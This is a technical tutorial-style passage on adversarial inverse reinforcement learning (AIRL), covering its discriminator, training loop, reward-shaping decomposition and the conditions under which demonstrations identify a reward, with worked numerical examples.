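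The restriction can also reduce performance when the environment stays the same. In the imitation tests of Fu and colleagues, AIRL with a state-only reward scored 892 on Half-Cheetah, a simulated running robot, against 1,840 with a state-action reward and 1,811 for the demonstrator. On Swimmer, another simulated robot, the scores were nearly equal, at 136 with the state-only reward and 139 with the state-action reward. Fu and colleagues do not explain why the two robots differ. They used the unrestricted version as their main entry in these tests because transfer was not the aim. When a penalty on actions is essential to the task, later methods keep the action in the reward and use demonstrations from several environments to resolve the ambiguity.

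## The AIRL discriminator and training loop

A state-only reward r(s) is not enough to distinguish a demonstrator's step from a learner's, because the two may take different actions in the same state and receive the same reward. AIRL therefore builds its classifier from a score f that includes r(s) but can also depend on the action and the next state.

### A classifier with the policy built in

The discriminator takes a single transition, made up of a state s, an action a and the next state s′, and outputs the probability that it came from the demonstrator:

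D(s,a,s′) = exp f(s,a,s′) / (exp f(s,a,s′) + π(a|s)).

Here π(a|s) is the probability that the learner's current policy assigns to the action. The program computes this probability from the policy and inserts it into D, so training the discriminator adjusts only f. Dividing D by 1 − D gives the odds, exp f / π(a|s), and the log-odds are f − log π(a|s). *Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) writes the discriminator as a logistic function of this difference. Fitting the discriminator is therefore logistic regression with a known offset, −log π(a|s). Without the offset, f would have to account for how often the learner chooses each action, and would change whenever the policy did.

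AIRL requires a stochastic policy. The open-source implementation in imitation, *Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning (AIRL)*, accepts only stochastic policies because it needs log π(a|s) to compute the discriminator's output.

The formula comes from the trajectory discriminator of Finn and colleagues, whose log-odds are the sum of f − log π over the steps of a trajectory, plus a constant. AIRL keeps one term of the sum. Kang (2026) cautions in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* that deriving a one-step classifier from the best trajectory classifier would give a different result, because it would have to account for every time and history that could produce that step. The justification for AIRL's one-step version is what it learns at its optimum and the signal it gives the policy.

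### What the best discriminator learns

Suppose a transition has frequency p in the demonstrations and q in the learner's transitions, and the discriminator trains on equal numbers of samples from each. The discriminator maximises the average of log D over the demonstrations plus the average of log(1 − D) over the learner's transitions. This transition contributes p log D + q log(1 − D). The derivative, p/D − q/(1 − D), is zero at D = p/(p + q), where the odds D/(1 − D) equal p/q.

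Each frequency is a product of how often the agent is in s, how likely it is to choose a there, and T(s′|s,a). Let ρ_E(s) and ρ_π(s) be the fractions of time that the demonstrator and the learner spend in s, and let π_E be the demonstrator's policy. Setting exp f / π(a|s) equal to p/q cancels both T and π(a|s), which leaves

f(s,a,s′) = log π_E(a|s) + log [ρ_E(s) / ρ_π(s)].

If the two agents visit the state equally often, the second term is zero and exp f is the demonstrator's action probability. Suppose a state has two actions, and the demonstrator chooses them with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2 and the learner with 0.5 each. The best discriminator outputs 0.8/(0.8 + 0.5) = 0.615 for the first action and 0.2/(0.2 + 0.5) = 0.286 for the second. Multiplying the discriminator's odds by the learner's probability gives exp f = 0.5 × 0.615/0.385 = 0.8 for the first action and 0.5 × 0.286/0.714 =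 0.2 for the second.

If the demonstrator visits this state twice as often as the learner, exp f doubles to 1.6 and 0.4, and D rises to 0.762 and 0.444. The difference in f between the two actions is still log 4, but both scores are higher by log 2 = 0.69, which encourages the learner to visit this state more often. *Forward and inverse reinforcement learning sharing network weights and hyperparameters* (2020) handles the two parts with separate classifiers. The first, trained on states alone, estimates the ratio of visits, and the second uses that estimate when it compares actions.

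The ratio of learner to demonstrated transitions in each training batch also matters. The imitation library uses equal numbers. With k times as many learner transitions, the best f would be lower by log k everywhere. This constant shift is harmless in a task that never ends, but if the agent can end an episode, a penalty on every step gives the agent a reason to do so early.

### The signal that trains the policy

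The learner receives log D − log(1 − D) for each transition. These are the log-odds again, so the signal is f(s,a,s′) − log π(a|s). Summed along the learner's trajectories, its average is

E_π[Σ_t f(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1}) − log π(a_t|s_t)].

The second term averages to the policy's entropy, so the learner has the same objective as a soft-optimal agent whose reward is f. The background section of the original paper by Fu and colleagues gives the corresponding signal for whole trajectories with its sign reversed, but Algorithm 1 in that paper has the correct sign.

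Gleave and Toyer observe that the signal is the sum of two rewards often used to train generators, log D and −log(1 − D), which have the same fixed point. According to *A Divergence Minimization Perspective on Imitation Learning Methods* (2019), this sum draws the learner towards state-action pairs that the demonstrator visits more often than the learner does, and away from those the demonstrator visits less often. GAIL's reward only discourages the learner from visiting pairs more often than the demonstrator does.

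The table follows the two-action state as the learner improves, assuming equal state visits and the best discriminator at each stage.

| Learner's policy | D | exp f | Training signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50, 0.50 | 0.615, 0.286 | 0.8, 0.2 | 0.47, −0.92 |
| 0.65, 0.35 | 0.552, 0.364 | 0.8, 0.2 | 0.21, −0.56 |
| 0.80, 0.20 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.8, 0.2 | 0, 0 |

When the learner matches the demonstrator, D is one half and the signal is zero for every action. The score f does not fade to zero, but the offset −log π cancels it. Algorithm 1 labels the signal "reward", but a copy saved at the end of a perfect run would be zero everywhere.

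There is some disagreement about what the policy step minimises. If the discriminator is at its optimum, the average signal is minus the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the learner's state-action visits from the demonstrator's, a measure of difference that is zero only when the two match. *A Divergence Minimization Perspective* therefore reads AIRL as minimising this divergence. *f-IRL* (2020) objects that the argument assumes an ordinary discriminator, without the policy inside it. A short calculation shows how far apart the two readings are. If f stays fixed while the policy changes from π_old to π, the average signal per step becomes

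−KL(ρ_π(s,a) ‖ ρ_E(s,a)) + KL(ρ_π(s) ‖ ρ_old(s)).

The extra term arises because f still contains the old visit frequencies. The term therefore still rewards the learner for entering states it used to visit too rarely, however often it visits them now. When the policy changes only slightly, the term is negligible and the readings agree, but a large change made before the discriminator has adapted can overshoot.

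### One round after another

Algorithm 1 of Fu and colleagues starts from a set of demonstrations, an untrained policy and an untrained discriminator, and then repeats four steps.

1. Run the current policy and record its trajectories.
2. Train the discriminator by logistic regression to separate the demonstrations from these trajectories.
3. Compute the signal log D − log(1 − D) from the updated discriminator.
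4. Improve the policy on that signal with any reinforcement learning algorithm.

In the two-action state, training would finish in one round if both steps ran to completion. The discriminator would find exp f = (0.8, 0.2), and the policy that maximises f plus entropy is exactly (0.8, 0.2). With neural networks and long tasks, neither step reaches its optimum before the other resumes. For the simulated robots, Fu and colleagues updated the policy with trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), which limits the size of each policy change. Each update used 10,000 steps of experience, or 2,000 for a simple pendulum. For a small task with a table of states, they used soft value iteration, which solves the soft Bellman equations by repeated substitution.

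The loop needs a simulator or a real environment, because each round requires fresh trajectories from the current policy. Kang points out that this rules out learning from a fixed log of behaviour. He adds that AIRL inherits the instability of adversarial training, in which the alternating updates may not converge, or may converge to the wrong solution. The method learns the optimum worked out above if it converges, but nobody has proved that it does in general.

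### The gradient argument and its assumptions

Fu and colleagues justify the loop in an appendix, by arguing that the discriminator's gradient matches the gradient of the maximum entropy likelihood. For simplicity they leave out discounting. The likelihood gradient is then

E_dem[Σ_t ∇r_θ] − E_θ[Σ_t ∇r_θ],

where E_dem averages over the demonstrations and E_θ over the trajectories that the model predicts for the current reward. Importance sampling estimates the second average without solving for the model's policy each time. It draws samples from a more convenient distribution μ and weights each one by the ratio of its probability under the model to its probability under μ. Fu and colleagues choose an even mixture of the learner's policy and a rough estimate of the demonstrator's, so that the samples cover the demonstrated behaviour even while the learner is still poor.

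The discriminator's gradient takes only a few lines. Differentiating log D gives (1 − D)∇f, and differentiating log(1 − D) gives −D∇f. At each step the objective therefore has the gradient

E_dem[(1 − D)∇f] − E_π[D∇f] = E_dem[∇f] − 2E_mix[D∇f],

where E_mix averages over demonstrations and learner samples in equal numbers. The factor 2D equals exp f divided by the average of exp f and π. Multiplying top and bottom by the learner's state-visit frequency turns it into an importance weight, with exp f(s,a) ρ_π(s) in the place of the model's state-action frequency. Fu and colleagues conclude that the two gradients agree, with f as the reward, when the policy is at its optimum for the current f. Apart from this and the missing discount, the argument also relies on their trajectory form of the likelihood, which is exact only for deterministic dynamics.

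The discriminator's gradient can differ from the likelihood gradient even when the policy is optimal. Suppose the task in the two-action state ends after one choice, the expert chooses the first action with probability 0.8, and both scores are log 0.5. The soft-optimal learner then chooses each action half the time, and D is 0.5. The discriminator's gradient with respect to the first score is 0.8 × 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.15, which is half the likelihood gradient of 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3. For the second score, the gradients are −0.15 and −0.3, so the two gradients point in the same direction.

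Adding log 2 to both scores does not change the learner's best policy. It does not change the likelihood gradient either, because the likelihood does not depend on the sum of the values of exp f in this state. But D rises to 2/3, and the discriminator's gradient becomes −0.07 for the first score and −0.27 for the second. This gradient lowers both scores because the values of exp f now sum to 2, and they can match the demonstrator's probabilities only if they sum to 1.

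*Non-Adversarial Imitation Learning and its Connections to Adversarial Methods* (2020) identifies one further condition that restores the match: the policy must also reproduce the demonstrator's distribution. This is because the samples come from a mixture of the demonstrations and the learner, but the importance weights divide by a mixture of the model and the learner. Importance sampling is valid only when these two mixtures are the same.

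Gleave and Toyer instead assume that f is already the soft advantage of some reward and that π is the corresponding policy. Then exp f equals π(a|s), D is one half everywhere, and the discriminator's gradient is exactly half the likelihood gradient, even if the learner does not yet resemble the demonstrator. They add that nothing keeps f a soft advantage during training, so their theorem does not prove convergence, though it gives some intuition for why AIRL often works. The theorem also covers only undiscounted tasks, while practitioners routinely apply AIRL to discounted ones.

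### Dividing the score into reward and shaping

Fu and colleagues first consider a discriminator with an unrestricted score f(s,a). At convergence, f equals log π_E(a|s), which is the soft advantage if the demonstrator is soft-optimal. At the fork between the two doors, f would be the substitute reward that sent the robot to the empty room after the swap. Kang notes that this f contains only the information in the demonstrator's choice probabilities, so in a small environment we could obtain it by counting choices, without adversarial training.

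To get a reusable reward, Fu and colleagues build the score from two functions:

f(s,a,s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s).

The reward term g is the candidate reward, and the shaping term h is a potential. When the true reward is state-only and the dynamics are deterministic, the soft advantage is r(s) + γV(s′) − V(s), which has the same form as the score f. The score can therefore fit the demonstrator perfectly with g equal to the true reward and h equal to the soft value function. In the robot's case, g would be 1 at the fork and in the charging room and 0 in the empty room, and h would be the potential that turned the true reward into the substitute. Other choices of g and h may fit equally well, depending on how the states are connected. The decomposability condition is meant to exclude all of them except those that only add constants. When next states are random, f is at best a noisy estimate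 of the advantage, because it uses only the one next state that occurred.

This division achieves nothing if g can also depend on the action, as the general formula of Fu and colleagues allows. As Kang shows for deterministic dynamics, every choice of h then has a g(s,a) that makes the score fit perfectly, just as every v has its own reward in the formula of Cao and colleagues. Restricting the inputs of g forces the value function into h.

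If training stops before the learner matches the demonstrator, the saved reward g can partly reflect the mismatch between them. Until they match, the best f includes the term log[ρ_E(s)/ρ_π(s)], which depends only on the current state, so g can absorb all of it. If the learner visits a state half as often as the demonstrator, for example, g can be too high there by log 2.

After training, the user discards h and trains a new policy on g in the target environment. Discarding h loses nothing and avoids several problems. h describes which states were valuable under the old dynamics, so if a wall has moved, keeping h will reward the new learner for moving towards a passage that is now closed, and the learner has to discover through experience that the gain cancels later. In a task that never ends, this doesn't change the optimal policy, because the full score f is g plus potential shaping evaluated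 at the state actually reached, and by the theorem of Ng and colleagues it has the same optimal policy as g under any dynamics. But the cancellation fails if episodes are cut short. With γ = 0.99 and a limit of 100 steps, the return under f still includes 0.37 times the value of h in the final state, which rewards finishing where the old value was high. The cancellation also fails if the target has a different discount factor.

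*Integrating AIRL-Based Reward Estimation into a Control Method Using Fuzzy Inference and Policy Gradient* (2026) still divides the score between g and h in the same way and alternates the same updates. This division requires a record of the next state. For this reason, Silue, Amaya-Corredor and colleagues (2026) used the unrestricted score f(s,a) in *Hybrid-AIRL*, which they applied to two-player poker, where players cannot see the full state. They found that AIRL struggled to learn an informative reward there, so they added a loss that penalizes departures from the demonstrator's actions and, where the true rewards of the demonstrated steps are known, a second loss that pulls f towards those rewards.

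### Settings in the original experiments

Fu and colleagues used a linear function for g on the simulated robots and a small two-layer neural network for h. The policy was another two-layer network, with 32 units per layer. They chose their settings by grid search. A linear g is a weighted sum of the numbers that describe the state, so it can reward forward speed but cannot single out one position in the middle of a room unless those numbers include the distance to it. A value function is usually far more complicated, so a linear g can represent little of it by mistake. The identification theorem does not require linearity, so the original paper's transfer results come from a more restricted model than the theorem describes.

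Fu and colleagues trained the discriminator on learner trajectories from the previous 20 rounds as well as the latest ones, to help it keep giving low scores to early mistakes. Late in training, the learner behaves much like the demonstrator and no longer makes those mistakes, so a discriminator trained only on the latest trajectories may stop giving them low scores. This does little harm to the current policy, which avoids the mistakes anyway, but a new policy trained from scratch on the final reward will make them at first and needs low rewards to learn to avoid them. Fu and colleagues describe mixing in older trajectories as only a partial remedy.

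Using the older samples introduces an error, because the formula for the optimum assumes that all the learner's transitions come from the current policy. Suppose the learner has reached (0.8, 0.2) in the two-action state, but half of its samples date from when it chose evenly, and the discriminator uses the current probabilities for all of them. The learner's samples then contain the actions in proportions 0.65 and 0.35, and the optimal exp f is 0.8 × 0.8/0.65 = 0.98 for the first action and 0.2 × 0.2/0.35 = 0.11 for the second. The ratio between them is 8.6 instead of 4. The error disappears once the policy has stayed nearly the same for 20 rounds.

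Fu and colleagues also set the entropy weight to 0.1 for the Ant, Swimmer and Half-Cheetah tasks and to 1 for the task of moving a point through a maze. The derivations above all use a weight of 1.

Episodes that end early can make a learned reward look better than it is. Gleave and Toyer point out that AIRL's training data stop when an episode ends, so the discriminator never learns a reward for what follows, and implementations in effect set it to zero. If the learned reward is positive everywhere, the agent will try to prolong the episode, and if it is negative everywhere, the agent will try to end it quickly. Either behaviour can be mistaken for skill at the task. Ilya Kostrikov and colleagues obtained seemingly competent behaviour from a constant positive reward on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot whose episode ends when it falls. Gleave and Toyer recommend comparing algorithms on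 tasks of fixed length, and the imitation library stops with an error if episode lengths vary, unless the user has allowed it.

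## The decomposability condition and recovery under deterministic dynamics

AIRL splits its score f into g and h. When the reward depends only on the state and the dynamics are deterministic, whether this split is unique up to constants depends only on which states the agent can reach from each state in one step.

### Linked states

Two states are linked if the agent can reach both in one step from the same state. If s₁ is linked with s₂ and s₂ with s₃, then s₁ is also linked with s₃. The decomposability condition of Fu and colleagues requires every state to be linked with every other state. Cao and colleagues find the name unfortunate, because the condition holds when the states cannot be split into separate groups. The condition lets us separate a sum of two functions into its parts.

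The condition is easier to check with a graph that lists every state twice, in a left-hand column as a current state and in a right-hand column as a next state. A line joins s on the left to s′ on the right whenever some action leads from s to s′. Two next states are linked if we can get from one to the other by following lines in either direction. In a task that never ends, every state leads to some next state, so every left-hand entry has at least one line. The condition therefore holds exactly when the whole graph is connected.

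The smallest example that fails the decomposability condition, from Gleave and Toyer, has two states, A and B, and the agent must alternate between them. In a graph with current states on the left and next states on the right, these transitions are two lines that share no endpoint. If the agent can also stay in A, a third line joins A on the left to A on the right and connects the graph.

### Separating two functions

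Suppose four functions of the state satisfy

a(s) + b(s′) = c(s) + d(s′)

for every possible transition from s to s′. Lemma B.1 of Fu and colleagues concludes that, under the decomposability condition, a differs from c only by a constant, and so does b from d.

To prove it, we label each state on the left of the drawing with u(s) = a(s) − c(s) and each state on the right with v(s′) = d(s′) − b(s′). The equation becomes u(s) = v(s′), so the labels at the two ends of every line are equal. Because the drawing is connected, a path of lines joins any two states, so every label in both columns equals the same number k. Hence a = c + k and b = d − k.

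The original lemma assumes that the equation holds for all s and s′, which, read literally, includes pairs of states that no action connects. The decomposability condition would then be unnecessary, because we could fix s and vary s′ over every state. Gleave and Toyer restate the lemma for possible transitions only, and the proof uses only these.

### Recovering the reward

Theorem C.1 applies the lemma to AIRL. It needs six premises, some of which Fu and colleagues leave implicit.

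1. The true reward r depends only on the state.
2. The learned reward term g depends only on the state.
3. The dynamics are deterministic.
4. The dynamics satisfy the decomposability condition.
5. The demonstrator is soft-optimal and training reaches its optimum, so that f equals the soft advantage A*.
6. This equality holds on every possible transition, which requires demonstrations that cover all of them.

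The conclusion is that g equals r up to a constant and h equals the soft value function V* up to a constant.

Setting f equal to the soft advantage gives

g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s) = r(s) + γV*(s′) − V*(s).

Kang writes the proof in terms of the two errors, Δ = h − V* and δ = g − r. Subtracting the right-hand side from the left leaves

δ(s) − Δ(s) + γΔ(s′) = 0, or Δ(s) − δ(s) = γΔ(s′).

One side of the last equation depends only on the current state and the other only on the next state. By the lemma, both sides equal the same number everywhere. So Δ has the same value k in every state, and δ(s) = k − γk. This gives

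h(s) = V*(s) + k and g(s) = r(s) + (1 − γ)k.

The original theorem has separate constants for g and h, but a single number k determines both. If γ = 0.99 and h is 20 too high in every state, then g is 0.2 too high in every state. The demonstrations do not determine k, but this is harmless in a task that never ends.

Gleave and Toyer add that γ must be positive. With γ = 0 and a state-only reward, the demonstrator has no reason to prefer any action, and Δ(s′) drops out of the equation. A small positive γ is enough in theory but makes the estimate sensitive to errors, because an error of e in an action's log probability becomes an error of e/γ in the values of the next states.

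The premises are hard to satisfy together. Rawat and Rust report that economic applications rarely satisfy the first and third, because people usually care about what they do as well as where they end up.

A soft-optimal demonstrator takes every action sometimes, so an endless record would contain every transition that is possible from the states it visits. A finite record leaves out rare transitions, and a missing transition supplies no equation, so the drawing has to be connected using only the lines in the data. Kang points out that the data don't constrain h in states that never appear as next states, or g in states that never appear as current states.

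### A chequerboard

Gleave and Toyer also describe a grid coloured like a chequerboard, on which every action moves the agent one square left, right, up or down, always to a square of the other colour. The drawing therefore has two separate pieces. One connects white squares on the left to black squares on the right, and the other connects black squares on the left to white squares on the right. All the black squares are linked with each other, as are all the white squares, but no black square is linked with a white one.

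The lemma still works within each piece. The error Δ must have one value p on all black squares and one value q on all white squares, but p and q can differ. The reward error is then

δ = p − γq on black squares and δ = q − γp on white squares.

With γ = 0.9, p = 1 and q = 0, the learned reward is 1 too high on black squares and 0.9 too low on white ones. An agent that starts on a black square collects an extra

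1 − 0.81 + 0.81 − 0.6561 + 0.6561 − … = 1

whatever route it takes. From a white square the extra is −0.9 + 0.9 − 0.729 + 0.729 − … = 0. The agent cannot choose a route that earns more of the extra reward, so its behaviour is the same as under the true reward. No number of demonstrations on this grid can tell the two rewards apart.

If the target environment has a "stay" action, waiting forever on a black square earns 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10 extra, and waiting forever on a white square loses 9. Suppose the true reward is 1 on a single white goal square and 0 elsewhere. In the source environment, an agent that starts on the goal can do no better than to keep stepping off and back on, for a return of 1/(1 − 0.81) ≈ 5.26. In the target environment, it should stay on the goal and collect 10. But the learned reward is 0.1 on the goal and 1 on every black square, so an agent trained on it steps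 onto a neighbouring black square and stays there. It collects the true reward only on its first step, for a return of 1.

If the source environment had allowed waiting, the demonstrations would have ruled this reward out. Gleave and Toyer add the "stay" action to the whole grid, but one square is enough. Suppose the demonstrator can wait on a single black square x. The new line from x on the left to x on the right joins the two pieces of the drawing. In the equation for this transition, δ(x) = p − γq and Δ(x) = p, so

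(p − γq) − p + γp = γ(p − q) = 0,

and p must equal q. With p = 1 and q = 0, the score for waiting on x would be 0.9 too high. It would imply that the demonstrator waits there e^0.9 ≈ 2.5 times as often as it actually does.

One square where the demonstrator can wait is enough to identify the reward in principle, but the estimated difference between the rewards of black and white squares then depends entirely on how often the demonstrator waits there. After 100 recorded waits, the logarithm of this frequency has a standard error of about 0.1. Even if every other frequency were known exactly, the estimated difference would have a standard error of about 0.1 × 1.9/0.9 ≈ 0.21. Cao and colleagues note that, in general, the accuracy of such results depends on how well conditioned the underlying linear equations are.

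Many grid simulators include the repair by accident, because an agent that walks into a wall stays where it is, which counts as a self-transition. Whether a grid satisfies the condition can therefore depend on how the programmer handled its edges.

Restricting the form of the reward can also help with recovery. Suppose the true reward and g are both weighted sums of the row and column numbers, plus a constant. Their difference δ has the same form, so it cannot alternate between two different values from square to square. So p − γq must equal q − γp, which again forces p = q. The decomposability condition is necessary when g can be any function of the state, but a weaker condition may be enough when g is restricted to a simpler form.

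### How much a failure leaves open

Cao and colleagues prove that, under deterministic dynamics, demonstrations identify a state-only reward up to a constant if and only if all states are linked. When this condition fails, the drawing shows how much remains unknown. *IRL Identification Boundaries*, part of econirl's software documentation, notes that different pieces can have different constants. If the drawing has five pieces, the reward has five free numbers, one of which corresponds to adding the same amount everywhere. A computer can count the pieces in one pass through the list of transitions.

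Cao and colleagues also describe a failure in terms of groups of states instead of links. It occurs when there is a group, smaller than the whole set of states, that the agent will be in after its next step exactly when it is in a second group now. The two groups may overlap. On the chequerboard, the agent will be on black after its next move exactly when it is on white now.

Whether the extra freedom matters depends on the target environment. In the three-state example of Fu and colleagues, state S leads to A or B, and both lead back to S. In the drawing, S on the left has lines to A and B on the right, and A and B on the left each have a line to S on the right. The drawing therefore has two disconnected pieces, so the example fails the condition. This does not contradict the original paper, because its argument from the example does not need the condition.

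A and B are still linked, so Δ and δ are each the same in both. Every state-only reward that fits the demonstrations is therefore exactly 2 higher at A than at B, which is the true difference. When the destinations of a and b are swapped, an agent trained on any of these rewards correctly switches to b.

The reward of S relative to A and B is unknown. For example, rewards of 1.8 in S, −1 in A and −3 in B fit the demonstrations as well as the true rewards of 0, 1 and −1. An agent trained on the fitted rewards still acts optimally after the swap, but if the target environment lets it stay where it is, it will stay in S, where its return is 18 under the fitted rewards and 0 under the true ones. Going to A and staying there would give a true return of 9.

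The fork between the two doors fails the condition in a different way. Nothing leads back to the fork, so its right-hand entry has no lines, which is why the demonstrations could not determine its reward. An error in that reward is harmless as long as the robot passes the fork only once. If the target environment has a door back to the fork, the error could make the robot leave the charging room.

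### Periodic environments

On the chequerboard and in the three-state example, the agent can return to a state only after an even number of steps. Both environments are therefore periodic, meaning that some number greater than 1 divides the length of every cycle. An environment without such a number is aperiodic. *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* considers a soft-optimal demonstrator that acts for a known number of steps from a fixed starting state under deterministic dynamics, with a reward that may depend on the action. It shows that if the agent can get from any state-action pair to any other, the reward is identifiable up to a constant over a long enough horizon exactly when the environment is aperiodic.

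The proof reduces identification to solving linear equations. In this setting the probability of a trajectory is proportional to the exponential of its return, so the relative frequency of two trajectories gives the difference between their returns. Each return is a sum of unknown rewards, and the demonstrations must include enough independent trajectories to solve for every reward. In an aperiodic environment there is a number T₀ such that the agent can reach every state-action pair in exactly T₀ steps from some starting pair, and a horizon of 2T₀ is long enough. On the chequerboard no horizon is long enough, because all routes of the same length from the same square end on the same colour.

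A strongly connected environment is aperiodic if it has at least one self-transition, because a self-transition is a cycle of length 1. *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* therefore recommends that neuroscientists design a maze so that the mouse can stand still if they want to infer its preferences from its path. The paper also gives a test for periodicity whose running time is proportional to the number of connections in the graph.

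A connected environment where the agent can undo each move in one step is decomposable exactly when it is aperiodic. If the agent can move from x to s and from s to y, it can also move from s back to x, so x and y are linked. States an even number of steps apart are therefore always linked. If some cycle has odd length, the agent can go round it to turn an odd number of steps into an even one, so all states are linked. Most mazes allow moves to be undone in this way, so one place to stand still is enough to satisfy both criteria.

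They can disagree when moves are irreversible. Cao and colleagues give an example in which A leads to B or C, B leads to A, and C leads to B. The cycles A–B–A and A–C–B–A have lengths 2 and 3, so the environment is aperiodic. But only B leads to A, and B leads nowhere else, so A is not linked with B or C. With γ = 0.9, we can add 1 to the reward in A and subtract 0.9 from the reward in B without changing the behaviour of a demonstrator who never stops. Starting from A, both routes add exactly 1 to the return:

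- through B, 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.81 × 1 = 1;
- through C, 1 + 0 − 0.81 × 0.9 + 0.729 × 1 = 1.

The last term of each line is the extra return from being back in A.

A deadline breaks this tie because the demonstrator changes its behaviour as time runs out, and these changes separate immediate reward from future value. If the demonstrator in A collects the reward there and in one more state, the change adds 0.19 to the route to B and 1 to the route to C, so it visibly shifts the choice towards C. Cao and colleagues show that a horizon of seven steps identifies the whole reward in this example. AIRL's theorem assumes a demonstrator whose policy does not change over time, so this information is unavailable and the theorem needs the stronger condition.

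For the same reason, adding a self-transition does not always repair the condition. Fu and colleagues correctly say that adding one at every state is enough in an ergodic environment, where the agent keeps returning to every state. Each state on the left then has a line to its own copy on the right, and the ordinary transitions connect the states to each other. Adding one at a single state may not help. In the example of Cao and colleagues, a self-transition at A or B joins the two pieces of the drawing, but one at C leaves A unlinked because C already belongs to the same piece in both columns.

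| Source environment | Pieces in the drawing | Identified without a deadline | Identified with a long enough known horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chequerboard | 2 | No | No |
| Chequerboard with one waiting square | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| Three states of Fu and colleagues | 2 | No | No |
| Three states of Cao and colleagues | 2 | No | Yes |
| The same, with waiting in C | 2 | No | Yes |
| The same, with waiting in A | 1 | Yes | Yes |

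### Momentum

Fu and colleagues state without proof that all the environments in their experiments satisfy the decomposability condition. Gleave and Toyer could not determine whether standard benchmarks, including Atari games and robots simulated in the MuJoCo physics engine, satisfy it. Physical simulations probably contain states of rest, where applying no force leaves everything in place, and *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* gives this as a reason to expect the simulations to be aperiodic. But a state of rest may not be enough to satisfy AIRL's decomposability condition.

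Suppose a trolley moves on a circular track with 20 positions and has a speed of −1, 0 or 1. On each step it moves by its current speed, and the action sets its speed for the next step. The trolley can stand still anywhere, but the action doesn't affect its next position, so all the next states available to the agent from a given state share the same position. States at different positions are therefore never linked, and the drawing has 20 pieces, one for each position.

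On a long straight track, this ambiguity makes it impossible to tell a preference for speed from a preference for distance. Let x be the trolley's position and v its speed, with γ = 0.99. A reward of 0.99v differs from a reward of 0.01x by

0.99v − 0.01x = γ(x + v) − x,

which is potential shaping with Φ = x, since x + v is the next position. The two rewards therefore produce the same demonstrations. They also remain equivalent if the target environment has a weaker motor or reversed controls, because the trolley still moves by v on each step. They differ on an icy track, where the wheels can turn without moving the trolley and v records the speed of the wheels. An agent trained on the reward for speed could then earn it by spinning the wheels in place.

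## Random transitions and the exact condition

Theorem C.1 covers only deterministic dynamics, but real transitions can be random, as when wheels slip or opponents make unexpected moves. Fu and colleagues also state a broader result, Theorem 5.1, which does not require deterministic dynamics and applies to any method of inferring rewards. Suppose the true reward r(s) is state-only, the dynamics satisfy the decomposability condition, and some method finds a state-only reward r′(s) with the same soft-optimal policy as r. According to the theorem, r′ is then disentangled with respect to all dynamics. The theorem is true for deterministic dynamics but false in general. Gleave and Toyer assume deterministic dynamics in every AIRL theorem they restate.

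### The gap in the proof

Because the two rewards give the same policy, Q′(s,a) = Q(s,a) − f(s) and V′(s) = V(s) − f(s) for some function f of the state. (This f is not AIRL's score.) Substituting both into the soft Bellman equation for r gives

Q′(s,a) = r(s) + γE[f(s′)] − f(s) + γE[V′(s′)],

where E averages over the next states that action a can lead to. Comparing this with the soft Bellman equation for r′ shows that

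r′(s) = r(s) + γE[f(s′)] − f(s).

The derivation is correct up to this point. Fu and colleagues then conclude that f must be equal at all successors of s (the states that can follow it). If so, the decomposability condition would extend this equality to every state, making f constant and r′ equal to r plus a constant.

The equation only requires the average of f over next states to be the same for every action, because r′(s), r(s) and f(s) do not depend on the action. When each action has a single outcome, this average is the value of f at that outcome, so f must be the same at every successor of s. But if outcomes are random, two actions can have the same average even though f differs between successors.

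### A state the agent cannot influence

Take three states and two actions. From every state, action a leads to states 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, and action b leads to them with probabilities 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25. Any state can follow any other, so all three are linked and the decomposability condition holds. The averages of f under the two actions are equal when

0.5f(1) + 0.25f(2) + 0.25f(3) = 0.25f(1) + 0.5f(2) + 0.25f(3),

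which simplifies to f(1) = f(2). The value of f(3) can be anything.

State 3 might be a storm that arrives on one day in four whatever the agent does, so we cannot infer the storm's reward from the agent's behaviour. Let γ = 0.9 and let the true rewards of states 1, 2 and 3 be 1, 0 and 0. Each action gives the same distribution over next states from every state, so the soft values of states 1 and 2 differ by 1, the difference in their rewards. The logarithm of the odds of choosing a over b is therefore 0.9 × 0.25 × 1 = 0.225, and the demonstrator chooses a 56 per cent of the time. Rewards of 1, 0 and 2 produce the same behaviour, as do rewards of 1, 0 and −1,000.

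In a target environment where action a always leads to state 1 and action b always leads to state 3, the agent can choose the storm. An agent trained on the true reward picks a 71 per cent of the time, while one trained on the rewards 1, 0 and 2 picks it 29 per cent of the time. The second reward is therefore not disentangled, even though it is state-only and fits the source demonstrations perfectly.

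Cao and colleagues had already observed that Fu and colleagues do not make the role of actions precise, and that the condition is insufficient on some readings. In their example, the only available action can lead to any state. All states are therefore linked, but watching an agent with no choices reveals nothing about its reward. Requiring two linked states to be reachable through different actions would exclude this case, but the theorem would still fail because the three-state environment also meets that stricter requirement.

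### The condition of Cao and colleagues

The decomposability condition asks only which transitions are possible. With random outcomes, the probabilities matter as well. To find the exact condition, choose one action a₀ as a reference and compare the others with it. The log-probability of an action is its soft advantage, and a state-only reward is the same for both actions, so the reward and the value of the current state cancel in the comparison:

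log π(a|s) − log π(a₀|s) = γ Σ_s′ [T(s′|s,a) − T(s′|s,a₀)] v(s′).

The left-hand side comes from the demonstrations. The soft values v(s′) are the only unknowns on the right-hand side, and they enter linearly. Cao and colleagues prove that a state-only reward can explain the policy if and only if some v solves this equation for every state and action. Their general formula then gives the reward from that v.

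The remaining question is whether the solution is unique. If v and v + w both solve the equations, then w must satisfy

Σ_s′ T(s′|s,a) w(s′) = Σ_s′ T(s′|s,a₀) w(s′) for every s and a.

For γ above 0, the demonstrations identify a state-only reward up to a constant if and only if constant functions are the only functions w whose expected value after one step does not depend on the action. To write this in matrix form, let T_a be the matrix of transition probabilities under action a, with a row for each current state and a column for each next state. The condition is then that constant vectors are the only vectors that every difference T_a − T_a₀ multiplies to zero.

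The condition is necessary because any non-constant w changes the reward by an amount that varies between states. The change is w(s) − γE[w(s′)]. It is at least (1 − γ) times the maximum of w where w is largest, and at most (1 − γ) times the minimum where w is smallest, so it differs between the two.

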